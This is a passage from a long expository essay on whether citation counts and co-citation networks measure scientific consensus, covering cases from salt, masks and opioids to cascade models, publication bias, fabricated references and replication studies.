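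The aim is reasonable, and the alternative is laborious. Traag admits that separating the negative citations in the cancer literature would have meant learning the researchers' vocabulary and reading thousands of papers, so the test used random ones instead. Miller notes that sorting citations by hand brings back the labour and subjective judgement that Shwed and Bearman wanted to avoid.

Shwed and Bearman's method still relies on judgement. Someone has to choose the keywords, decide what counts as a sustained low score, and read the papers to find out what the agreement is about. The smoking case shows how much this last step matters. According to the grant summary, modularity revealed a surprising level of contestation over smoking during the 1970s. Shwed and Bearman interviewed the scientists responsible and found that they had been working on a safer cigarette. People who design a safer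 cigarette presumably accept that ordinary ones are dangerous, so the interviews revealed that their work looks at least as much like a speciality as like dissent, which the modularity scores alone could not show.

Modularity also tends to miss small groups in large networks, a problem Traag calls the resolution limit. A few dozen dissenting papers in a literature of many thousands could be merged into a larger group. This might do little harm if the dissenters have no standing, like those who deny that HIV causes AIDS, but in the 1980s the few researchers who thought that bacteria caused stomach ulcers were right.

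### A test case from the Supreme Court

In 2013, while the US Supreme Court was considering two cases on same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said there was "considerable disagreement" among sociologists about children raised by same-sex couples. To test this claim, adams and Light applied Shwed and Bearman's procedure to 19,430 publications from the Web of Science.

Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low, much as it had in the literature on climate change. A low score does not show what researchers agree about, so adams and Light read the most cited tenth of the papers in each of four periods. In the period ending in 1985, the findings were mixed. By 1990, researchers were separating the effects of having a gay or lesbian parent from the effects of divorce, and had begun to find no differences. The leading papers from the periods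 ending in 2000 and 2010 overwhelmingly found no differences, and the few exceptions reported advantages for the children of same-sex parents.

The argument depends more on the reading than on the curve. The keyword search also picked up much irrelevant work, including twin studies that compared same-sex siblings. As a check, Adams and Light started from the references in court briefs and a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*, followed citations outward for one, two and three steps, and repeated the analysis on these smaller sets of 523, 1,667 and 2,912 papers. The curves had the same general shape but fell later in the smaller sets. Adams and Light took this as a sign that the result was robust, but it could also mean that many growing literatures produce a curve like this, whatever their authors think.

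Modularity can also mislead when a citation network doesn't distinguish supportive citations from critical ones. The sociologist Mark Regnerus challenged the view that there were no differences between children of same-sex parents and other children, and Adams and Light report that several researchers then cited him solely to debunk his work. Each of these citations ties the dissenting paper more closely to the main literature, so a rebuttal can lower modularity and look like agreement.

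Critics of the consensus also objected that most of the studies did not use representative samples. Adams and Light point out that these critics accept that researchers agreed and dispute only whether the evidence was good enough. The structure of a citation network can't settle that dispute, although a later reanalysis of Regnerus's own survey data also found no differences.

### When references follow stance

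A co-citation network can reveal opposing camps if people choose their references to fit a conclusion. *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses* compares 77 highly cited scientific papers about masks with 81 popular sources that Twitter users shared while arguing about masks, including news articles, government pages, videos and long posts. Both sets were written during the first year or so of the COVID-19 pandemic.

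The researchers scored each citation +1 if it was positive or neutral and −1 if it was negative. For each pair of papers that a source cited, they multiplied the two scores, so the pair gained a link of +1 if the source accepted both or rejected both, and −1 if it accepted only one. They kept only pairs that at least three sources had cited together, because otherwise a single long reference list could form a group. Then they looked for groups of papers with many positive links and few negative ones.

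The scientists' references formed three groups by field and method: the physics of mask materials, the epidemiology of masks in the pandemic, and older public health studies in hospitals and households. The popular sources cited largely the same literature, but their references formed two main groups, one used to support masks and one to oppose them.

Most papers in all three scientific groups suggested that masks work, so there were too few opponents for references to split by stance. This result therefore does not show that scientists choose references by topic even when they disagree. The study presents the scientists' references as a shared literature, not as proof of a consensus. To learn whether co-citation separates scientists who disagree, researchers would have to run the same analysis on a question that divides a field more evenly.

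Distinguishing negative citations from the rest made little difference to the scientists' network because only 32 of their 2,426 citations, or 1.3 per cent, were negative. Most of the 32 were to a few papers whose methods were seen as weak, including one that had cautioned against cloth masks and one that had found a large benefit from masks, so they did not divide the literature into two sides. Negative citations were more common in popular sources, at 89 of 1,496, or 6 per cent.

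In the example of P and Q, suppose that papers 1 and 3 accept P and criticise Q, while paper 2 does the reverse. Each contributes −1, so the link between P and Q changes from 3 to −3. In the mask study, however, a conflicting result alone does not count as negative. If all three papers merely reported that P and Q reached different results, the link would be +3, the same as for two papers that agree. The link would also be +3 if all three papers dismissed both P and Q as badly done.

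Even where references do follow stance, a paper's place in the network shows how people use it, which may differ from what it found. One study concluded that N95 respirators were no better than surgical masks at preventing flu, and that surgical masks might be a suitable substitute. Three anti-mask websites quoted its results without the context, which made it appear that neither kind of mask worked. Popularity was not a reliable guide either, since sources that approvingly cited papers in the anti-mask group were shared 124,000 times on Twitter, compared with 76,000 for sources that approvingly cited the pro-mask group.

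### The salt papers

Research on salt is the best example of a scientific field with two sizeable camps. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, collected 269 reports published between 1978 and 2014 on whether eating less salt prevents heart disease, strokes or deaths. Two of them classified each report by its conclusion and found that 146 supported the idea of reducing salt across the population, 88 contradicted it and 35 were inconclusive.

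Among 2,156 citations between these reports, the odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high if the two had reached the same conclusion (95 per cent confidence interval 1.38 to 1.65). This estimate adjusts for report type, date and journal. In the model's reference case, the chance of a citation is about 21 per cent when the conclusions match and about 15 per cent when they don't.

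Trinquart and colleagues describe the result as two silos, with no genuine scientific conversation between them. An odds ratio of 1.51 shows a clear preference for citing one's own side, but the two camps still cited each other a good deal. Only a third of the reports opposed salt reduction, so at these odds roughly 42 per cent of an opposing report's references would be to its own side and the rest to reports with other conclusions, if nothing else affected the choice.

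Some reports may have cited the other side to criticize it. Trinquart and colleagues did not record whether citations were positive or negative. If many citations between camps were negative, the division was deeper than the odds ratio suggests.

The reports in each camp were also far from independent. About a quarter of the authors on each side wrote three-quarters of its reports. Co-authors usually held the same position, though this is partly because Trinquart and colleagues assigned authors their positions from the reports they had signed. The 146 supporting reports still come from far fewer than 146 separate judgements.

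Citation counts barely reflected the dispute. Supportive and inconclusive reports had a median of two citations and contradictory reports had a median of one, and there was no clear evidence that reports with any one conclusion were more likely to be among the most influential. Trinquart and colleagues could identify the two camps only because they had first recorded each report's conclusion.

### What a network needs

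Each of these studies became informative when researchers added something that the citation links did not contain:

| Pattern in the network | What could produce it | What would tell the explanations apart |
|---|---|---|
| Authors often cite two papers together | The papers agree, or they are rivals on the same question | What each paper concludes |
| Two groups rarely cite each other | Opposing camps, or different specialities | The topics and conclusions of the papers |
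| Modularity falls | A dispute ends, critics cite their opponents more, or editors change a journal's practice | What the citing passages say, and what the papers conclude over time |
| Papers tend to cite others with the same conclusion | Selective citation, or a judgement that the other side's studies are weak | The quality of the studies on each side |

Analyzing the papers' wording supplies only part of this. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) measures consensus across whole disciplines by how heavily papers' titles and abstracts concentrate on a few key terms. Evans and colleagues note that Shwed and Bearman did not intend their method for whole disciplines, where some harmless disagreement is normal. The text measure separates the natural from the social sciences fairly consistently. But P and Q would use nearly the same vocabulary,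 so a measure of shared terms would treat them much as co-citation does.

Trinquart and colleagues describe classifying papers by their conclusions as burdensome and suggest that machine learning could reduce the work. The mask researchers are more doubtful about labelling citations automatically, because scientists often word their criticism cautiously.

Even an accurate citation map of two camps would not show whether both had good evidence. Neal (2016), in *The salt wars described but not explained*, accepts that salt researchers are polarised but objects that Trinquart and colleagues did not assess the quality of the research the reports cited most. Controversial papers attract readers and citations whether their data are weak or strong, and journals gain from publishing them. Neal has a stake as chair of the Australian division of a group that campaigns for salt reduction, and he thinks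 the evidence favours reducing salt. The point about polarisation still holds, because two groups of papers can cite their own sides for decades even if one side has much better evidence.

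## How counts grow and how errors spread through citation

Some of the reports in the salt debate depended on one another, and citations can be even less independent, because authors usually choose their references after seeing which papers others have cited. A citation count supports a claim only if enough of the citing authors judged the claim independently.

### Cumulative advantage

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of similar quality. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price published a mathematical model of the same process in citations, which is now usually called cumulative advantage. In his model, the more citations a paper has, the more likely it is to be cited again.

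A simple model shows how much luck can affect citation counts. Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far. The first new citation is equally likely to go to either paper. The paper that gets it then has two of the three citations, and therefore a two-thirds chance of getting the next one.

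Every split of the new citations is equally likely. After two, for example, there is a 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 chance that A got both, a 1/3 chance that B got both, and a 1/3 chance that they got one each. By the time the papers have 100 citations between them, A is equally likely to have any total from 1 to 99. In 50 of those 99 cases, A has either 25 or fewer or 75 or more, so about half the time one of two equally good papers ends up with at least three times the citations of the other. If each citation were a fair coin toss, a gap that large would appear less than once in a million tries.

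In real citations, cumulative advantage is hard to tell from merit, because famous scientists may simply write better papers. To separate the two, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang studied 3,636 papers that 424 scientists had published before winning a prestigious post at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research funder, as MIT News reported in *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*. They paired each paper with one from the same journal and date that had the same early citation pattern but whose author had not won. After the awards, the winners' papers gained 12 per cent more citations than expected. The boost was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals, where readers had less information for judging a paper's quality.

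The papers had not changed, so the extra citations came from their authors' new status. The 12 per cent increase is far smaller than the gaps in the two-paper model, but it measures the effect of one award on papers that already had a citation record. It doesn't measure the effect of an early lead on a new paper.

Seeing a paper's citation count also affects how people judge it. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 references in their own recent papers. In an experiment within the survey, some authors saw the referenced paper's citation count and others did not. Seeing a low count made authors rate the paper's quality lower. Authors also read papers more superficially if they thought less of them. Authors had found most of the papers in the sample through database searches, which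 commonly display citation counts beside the results. According to a summary of the study on Social Science Space, these signals hurt roughly nine papers for every one they help.

The survey also gives some support for using citation counts. References to the most cited papers were two to three times as likely to have substantially influenced the citing author, and someone who has read a paper closely is better able to notice that it is wrong. But authors reported that 54 per cent of all their references had influenced them little or not at all, so they had little reason to check those papers.

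### What normalised counts correct

Apart from merit and luck, citation counts depend on a paper's field, age and type. A paper in a large field has more potential citers, and an older paper has had more time to be cited. Review articles tend to attract more citations than reports of experiments. Seven of the ten most cited papers listed in *Trends in global amyotrophic lateral sclerosis research from 2000 to 2022*, a survey of research on a fatal nerve disease, are reviews. *Selective citation in scientific literature* reports that papers on the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, have a median of one citation from other papers on the subject, while two early papers, from 2007 and 2008, have more than 50 each.

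Normalised counts adjust for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. Suppose a mathematics paper has 12 citations and similar papers average 4, while a cell biology paper has 60 and similar papers average 30. The mathematics paper scores 3, higher than the biology paper's 2, although it has only a fifth as many citations.

Normalisation makes comparisons between fields fairer, but it can't remove differences that arise within a field. Even if the two equally good papers in the model shared a field, a year and a type, their normalised scores would differ threefold half the time. Gautret's hydroxychloroquine paper would score about 82, its 3,452 citations in the Scopus survey divided by the survey's average of 42. This normalisation is reasonable because the other articles were on the same disease and dated from the same few years.

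### Information cascades

Cumulative advantage explains how one paper can become more popular than an equally good rival, but it doesn't by itself explain how a whole field could accept a false claim. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons sensibly, through a process they called an informational cascade.

Suppose researchers publish verdicts on a claim one after another. Each examines the evidence privately and judges correctly 70 per cent of the time. Each can see the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. By Goldman's method, one verdict multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. If the first two researchers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third starts afresh. If they agree, the third sees odds of 2.33 × 2.33, or about 5.4 to 1, in favour of their view.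 If her own examination points the other way, the odds fall to 2.33 to 1, which still favours the others, so she sides with them. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have agreed whatever she found, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was.

Once one side leads by two, then, everyone follows. The chance that the first two researchers are both right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that they are both wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they split and the process begins again with the next two. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability

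0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.155

or about 15.5 per cent of the time, whether ten researchers join it or ten thousand. If 100 researchers judged independently at the same 70 per cent accuracy, a majority of them would be wrong less than once in 100,000 times.

The calculation assumes that when a researcher's own judgement exactly balances the earlier verdicts, she follows her own. If she tosses a coin instead, the cascade is wrong about 25 per cent of the time.

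Cascades of this kind are easy to break. If a researcher has a better method that everyone knows is right 90 per cent of the time, her evidence carries odds of 9 to 1, which outweighs the 5.4 to 1 behind the cascade. She can publish against it, and later researchers will start using their own judgement again. Scientists also read one another's data, not just their conclusions, so a large, well-run trial ought to stop a cascade if people hear about it.

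### Beta amyloid in muscle disease

Citation cascades, in which authors rely on earlier citations of a claim instead of the evidence, are hard to see from any one paper. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, reconstructed one by tracing a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the literature. The claim is that beta amyloid builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. This protein is known for its role in injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease.

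Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the PubMed database for every English-language paper that might discuss the claim. He found 242 that did, which made 675 citations when discussing it, and he classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked his reading of 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with relevant data.

Ten papers contained original data on whether these molecules appear abnormally in patients' muscle. Four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. All four supporting papers came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the six critical papers came from independent laboratories. Between them, they examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The other seven patients had five or fewer affected fibres, in samples that typically contain thousands.

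The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the critical papers. Greenberg called this citation bias. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones, so the bias was against unwelcome results and not unpopular researchers. One of those two papers reported that immune cells in the muscle produced beta amyloid in several other muscle diseases too. In later papers, the laboratory's members cited original data on beta amyloid 104 times but never cited that paper.

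Greenberg calls the growth of support without new data amplification. Authors amplify a claim when they back it by citing reviews or other papers that contain no evidence on it. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper to another. If 20 papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they create 80 paths to those experiments without any new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95 per cent of all the paths. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths.

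He also found that authors had created claims through citation, which he called invention. One paper had suggested that beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as having established that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this idea led to papers that made no statement on the order of events. Seven papers presented conference abstracts as full articles. In another case, a study had found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited it as confirming the claim, and within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

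Greenberg also found citation bias or invention in eight of nine successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health that discussed the claim.

He tested whether bias alone could explain the imbalance by simulating a network in which every author who cited supportive data also cited the equivalent critical data available at the time. In this simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities, meaning papers that are central in the pattern of citations.

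A tool that labelled the stance of each citation would not have detected a problem. Dividing supportive citations by supportive plus critical ones, as scite does with its own stricter labels, gives 636 ÷ 657, or about 0.97. The citations did reflect the citing authors' acceptance of the claim, but those authors had not reached that view independently.

Greenberg ran no experiments on the disease, so his study shows that the belief was poorly supported, not that it was false. He chose the claim because it mattered to patients, and this one case can't show how common such cascades are. He suspected that many beliefs in biomedicine form this way but thought that many of them rest on sound data.

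### A letter about opioids

The claim about beta amyloid grew from several laboratory papers, but a more famous claim grew from a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in January 1980. Porter and Jick had checked the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic painkiller. They found only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among the patients who had received these drugs and had no history of addiction, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients.

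Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, traced 608 later works that cited the letter, and two reviewers read how each one described it. Of these works, 439 (72.2 per cent) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8 per cent) did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Citations rose noticeably after the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Doctors prescribed it to people who took it at home for long periods, and the letter had no data on such patients.

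Normalising citation counts by article type and age would have made the letter look more authoritative. Eleven other letters published in the same journal in the same months had a median of 11 citations, and this one had about 55 times as many.

How much harm the letter did is disputed. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis in North America by calming doctors' fears. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, called the letter the key piece of literature that manufacturers used to persuade front-line doctors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter*. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, thought it unlikely that the letter had a profound effect on its own, and saw it as typical of the ways drug companies and others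 influenced medicine. Either way, hundreds of authors passed on a conclusion that went beyond the evidence, and few can have checked the letter itself. It takes about a minute to read, but until the journal put its archive online in 2010, reading it meant finding a printed copy.

Approving citations had become much less common by the time Leung and colleagues wrote, so the field corrected itself, but the old citations still count towards the total.

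### Positive results collect more citations

Greenberg and Leung each studied a single case that had gone wrong. Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, pooled 52 studies to measure citation bias more generally. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors concluded that their hypothesis was supported received 2.7 times as many (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences.

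Suppose ten equally good studies support a hypothesis and ten do not. If the supportive studies draw 2.7 times as many citations, they receive 73 per cent of the total, and citation counts make an evenly divided literature look like clear support for the hypothesis.

Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish physician who published an early study of citation bias in 1987, questions how thorough this work was. In *Citation bias*, he points out that Duyx and colleagues missed two of his own papers, although both had "reference bias" in their titles. He also discusses a study in which significant results drew twice as many citations, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for journal prestige. Gøtzsche argues that this adjustment is a mistake, because a positive result may draw more citations precisely by getting into a better journal. For someone using counts to judge a claim, it matters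 little whether the extra citations came from the journal's prestige. Those citations would be a fair guide if prestigious journals published better studies, but according to Gøtzsche, Duyx and colleagues found no link between a study's quality and its citations.

Gøtzsche's most striking example is research on reducing house dust mites to help people with asthma. In 1998 his team reviewed the trials and found no effect on patients. Several years later, he and a colleague examined 38 review articles that recommended physical measures such as special bedding covers. In 27 of them, the reference list had a higher share of positive trials than the literature available at the time, and only one had a lower share. The trial the reviews cited most often had seven patients per group. Gøtzsche was defending his own findings, but anyone can check the proportions.

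Citation bias can also favor unsupportive studies. In a group of reviews on pneumococcal vaccines, unsupportive trials were twice as likely to be cited as supportive ones, perhaps because they were newer.

None of this has to be deliberate. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop, who studies children's language problems, recalls regularly citing three twin studies that all found a strong genetic influence. For a year or two she left out a fourth study with very different results, although she had worked with its authors and knew it well. She had formed a clear view and had trouble remembering evidence that didn't fit.

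If authors favoured only their own side, their preferences could partly cancel out in a total citation count. The bisphenol A study found little sign of this. Positive studies were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited, but the citing authors' own results made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.06, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.42). Nearly all citing authors seem to have favoured positive studies, and adding more citations doesn't average out a shared bias.

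### How a false claim can become accepted

Bias can enter before anyone cites a paper, because researchers and journals often leave negative results unpublished. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models the effect. Researchers test one claim repeatedly until readers are confident enough to accept it as fact or reject it. In a typical version, a test supports the claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. Every positive result is published, but only a fraction of the negative ones are. Readers update their confidence correctly after each publication, except that they don't know results are missing.

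A positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, and a negative result divides them by 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75. If the claim is false and only 5 per cent of negative results are published, then out of 1,000 tests, 50 wrongly support the claim and all 50 are published. The other 950 contradict it, and about 48 of those are published. Readers therefore see roughly one positive result for each negative one, and every such pair multiplies the odds by 16 ÷ 4.75, or about 3.4, so they become more confident in the false claim as they read more research.

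With these error rates, the average publication moves readers towards the truth only if more than about 9 per cent of negative results are published. If fewer are published, demanding stronger evidence doesn't help much, because the extra papers also point the wrong way on average. Nissen and colleagues found that when tests gave more false positives, stricter standards could make readers more likely to accept a false claim.

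Real publication rates can be close to this tipping point. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. Negative trials were therefore published as negative at about 13 per cent of the rate at which positive trials were published as positive. Citation bias lowers the effective rate further for anyone who finds papers by following references. The rate falls to about 8 per cent if positive papers draw 1.6 times as many citations as negative ones, and to about 5 per cent if they draw 2.7 times as many. This rough calculation combines figures from different literatures, but it shows how two moderate biases can together cross the tipping point.

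In the model, readers almost always end up accepting true claims. A failed test of a famous idea is newsworthy, so negative results may get easier to publish as a claim becomes established. If they do, readers become much less likely to accept false claims. Negative results do seem to follow this pattern in practice. After evolutionary ecologists first proposed that animals with more symmetrical bodies are more attractive to mates, the early papers all reported strong associations, and negative results appeared in growing numbers later. A high citation count from a claim's first few years therefore deserves less trust than the same count after other groups have had time to test the claim and publish any negative results.

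### References to papers that do not exist

Language models have made some cases of citing without reading easier to detect. Asked for references, a model without access to a database can produce a plausible title, plausible authors and a respected journal for a paper that doesn't exist. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14 per cent for the best model to 95 per cent for the worst. The prompts asked for lists of references on a topic, which is not how most people use these models when they write, and newer models may do better.

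Xu and colleagues then checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Software flagged 2,530 references whose titles didn't match any known paper closely enough, and 16 research assistants spent about a month tracing them by hand. They confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers. Of the invalid references, 603 pointed to works that nobody could find, and the rest had badly wrong details.

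An average of 0.89 per cent of papers contained at least one invalid reference from 2020 to 2024, compared with 1.61 per cent in 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but Xu and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the tools caused the increase. Researchers also made such errors before language models existed. The true number is probably higher, because the software compared only titles and would miss an invented reference that resembled a real one.

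Even so, 739 in 2.2 million is about one reference in 3,000, far too few to distort citation counts directly. The finding matters more as evidence of how authors work. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist can't reflect anyone's judgement of it, and the authors, their co-authors and the reviewers all failed to catch these references.

In a survey by the same team, 39 of 94 researchers admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Most of the 30 reviewers did not check references thoroughly. People tend to understate bad habits, so the real rates may be higher.

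Copied mistakes are an ambiguous sign that someone cited a paper without reading it. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a well-known paper on AugMix, a method for making image recognition more reliable. Xu and colleagues traced the probable source to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website where many conferences host papers. Someone could read the AugMix paper carefully and still paste in the wrong title. Fabricated references are a clearer sign of citing without reading, although some of the untraceable ones may be internal documents or papers that no database lists.

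### When trusting other people's reading makes sense

Researchers cannot check everything they cite. A biologist who uses a statistical method, a sequencing machine and a protein database relies on the work of thousands of people, and research would stall if scientists tried to examine it all. Greenberg accepts that authors often repeat claims because they trust the published opinion of expert colleagues, and that these claims are often sound.

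The cascade model supports this defence. A researcher who joins the cascade is right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if she relies on her own examination alone, so following the others is the better choice for her. But it harms those who come later, because her verdict gives them no new information. An outsider who treats 1,000 such verdicts as independent judgements will be almost certain of a claim that has a 15.5 per cent chance of being false.

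A few independent checks can repair much of this. Suppose 21 of the 1,000 researchers reported their own judgement whatever the others thought, and readers knew which 21 they were. The majority of those 21 would be wrong only about 2.6 per cent of the time. The number of independent checks behind a claim therefore matters much more than the number of people who repeat it, and a citation count does not distinguish the two.

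Trusting earlier authors works when somebody they relied on looked at the evidence, contrary results are as easy to find as supportive ones, and the claim keeps its meaning from paper to paper. In the beta amyloid literature, people had done the experiments, but later authors rarely mentioned the unfavourable ones. With the opioid letter, the claim's meaning changed. Porter and Jick had looked at real records, and later authors weren't ignoring a rival letter. But the patients had been in hospital, and most authors who repeated the conclusion left that out.

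## Do highly cited findings hold up?

Citation counts can measure consensus only if they differ between claims that experts accept and claims that experts dispute. The most direct test would be to ask the relevant experts about each of a few hundred claims and compare their answers with the citation counts. Researchers have rarely done anything like this. Instead, they have compared citation counts with reviewers' scores for papers and with replication results, and tracked how a paper's citations change after someone refutes it.

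These comparisons bear on three separate questions, whose answers can differ: whether a paper is good, whether its finding is true, and whether experts accept it. For about thirty years, doctors accepted a false explanation of stomach ulcers. Chance can also lead a careful trial to the wrong answer or a careless one to the right answer. So even a strong link between citations and the quality of papers would not show that citations track agreement among experts.

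### Citations and reviewers' marks

The best evidence in favour of citation counts comes from national research assessments. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework, panels of academics score universities' submitted work on originality, significance and rigour. In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, Traag and Waltman (2018) compared the panels' scores with citation metrics and found closer agreement for whole institutions than for single papers.

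Averaging can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in papers' scores comes from the strength of their departments, that the same is true of their citations, and that the remaining variation in scores is unrelated to the remaining variation in citations. Across single papers, scores and citations then have a correlation of 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Across departments that each submit n papers, the correlation between the average score and the average count is

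0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/n)

With 50 papers per department, this comes to 0.93. Yet a reader who knows which department a paper came from learns nothing more about its quality from its citations. The close agreement between departments' averages is useful to a funding body, but an AI research assistant has to choose between individual papers.

The link between citations and expert judgment is weak for single papers. *A memory-theoretic account of citation propagation* describes a study in which chemists chose the three most significant articles from an issue of the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. The paper reports a correlation of 0.19 between their choices and the articles' citations 13 years later, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation. For the articles that the chemists would share with others, the correlation was 0.06.

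Reviewers are partly to blame, because they often disagree with one another. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) describes an experiment in which Peters and Ceci changed the authors' names on 12 articles that psychology journals had already accepted, then submitted them again. The journals rejected most of them, citing serious flaws in method. At a leading machine learning conference, two panels independently judged the same sample of submissions, and the organisers estimated that 60 per cent of decisions were arbitrary, compared with 78 per cent if the decisions had been made purely by chance.

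If two reviewers' marks have a correlation of 0.25, even a perfect measure of quality could have a correlation of at most 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with one reviewer's marks. The chemists' 0.19 is therefore not as poor as it looks, though still low.

### Citations and replication

Replicating a study tests its claim again with new data, which checks the finding more directly than a reviewer's mark does. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, combined three projects that had repeated experiments from leading journals, covering 41 papers from psychology, 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more Google Scholar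 citations than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

The press release said that the failed papers were cited "153 times more", an error that the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) pointed out in a blog post. The real gap is 153 citations, which is modest. In the data file, which covers more papers than the main analysis, the average paper had 438 citations and the standard deviation was about 710, so the gap is about a third of the average but only a fifth of a standard deviation. Guessing which of two papers had failed from their citation counts would probably be little better than a coin toss.

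Gelman also agreed with Carol Ting, a reader of the blog, that it is a mistake to call a paper "nonreplicable" because one new study did not reach statistical significance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried a graded measure, the size of the effect in the replication relative to the original. Papers whose effect replicated at full size had about 85 fewer citations than papers whose effect vanished, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

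Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, criticised Serra-Garcia and Gneezy for using Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. In their data, the variance was more than a thousand times the mean. Their standard errors allow for this mismatch, which weakens the objection. But with counts this uneven, an unadjusted difference between two groups of 40 papers would have a standard error of about 160 citations, roughly the size of the gap. The result's statistical significance therefore depends heavily on how the model adjusts for differences between the papers.

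Raff also found 139 papers in the data file instead of 80 and could not work out how to select the 80. The 139 are probably all the studies in the three projects, which covered 100, 18 and 21. According to the original paper, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy kept only the studies whose outcome experts had bet on beforehand, which left 41 of the 100 psychology studies and 80 overall.

Raff reran the analysis on the larger sample in six versions, two of which added medical studies. Failed papers did not have more citations in any of them. Google Scholar counts showed no clear difference, while Semantic Scholar counts were higher for the successful papers. These reruns are also an imperfect test because they pool different fields. Psychology papers failed more often and had fewer citations than papers from *Nature* and *Science*, which by itself makes failed papers look less cited. Raff's preferred model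 avoids this problem by estimating citation rates separately for each field. It showed no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science, and a positive one in medicine.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that psychology shows little or no citation gap between findings that failed to replicate and those that replicated, as Yang, Youyou and Uzzi had reported in 2020. Their estimate of the gap was largest for papers from *Nature* and *Science*, of which only eight failed. The evidence that failed findings attract more citations is therefore thin, and the evidence that sound findings do is no better in these fields.

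Dougherty and Horne used a larger collection of 190 replications, of which 80 succeeded. When citations were the only predictor, a tenfold increase in a paper's count multiplied the odds of success by about 1.17, which would raise the chance from 42 to 46 per cent, with an interval of 34 to 58 per cent. In a second model that also accounted for journal prestige and number of authors, the same increase would raise the chance to about 56 per cent, but the interval still just included no effect. Their Bayes factors favoured no relationship in both models.

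The independent expert in Goldman's example multiplied the odds by 4, so on the simpler model ten times as many citations are much weaker evidence than one such expert.

Dougherty and Horne also looked at careless reporting, which concerns the quality of a paper more than the truth of its finding. They used the output of a program that recalculates p-values from the statistics reported in 45,144 articles. In 12.6 per cent of the articles, at least one error changed whether a result counted as significant, usually by making a nonsignificant result look significant. Articles with such errors averaged 52.1 citations and the others 46.8, but the difference disappeared after controlling for the year, the area of psychology and the number of tests in each article.

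### Where counts do better, and what the samples leave out

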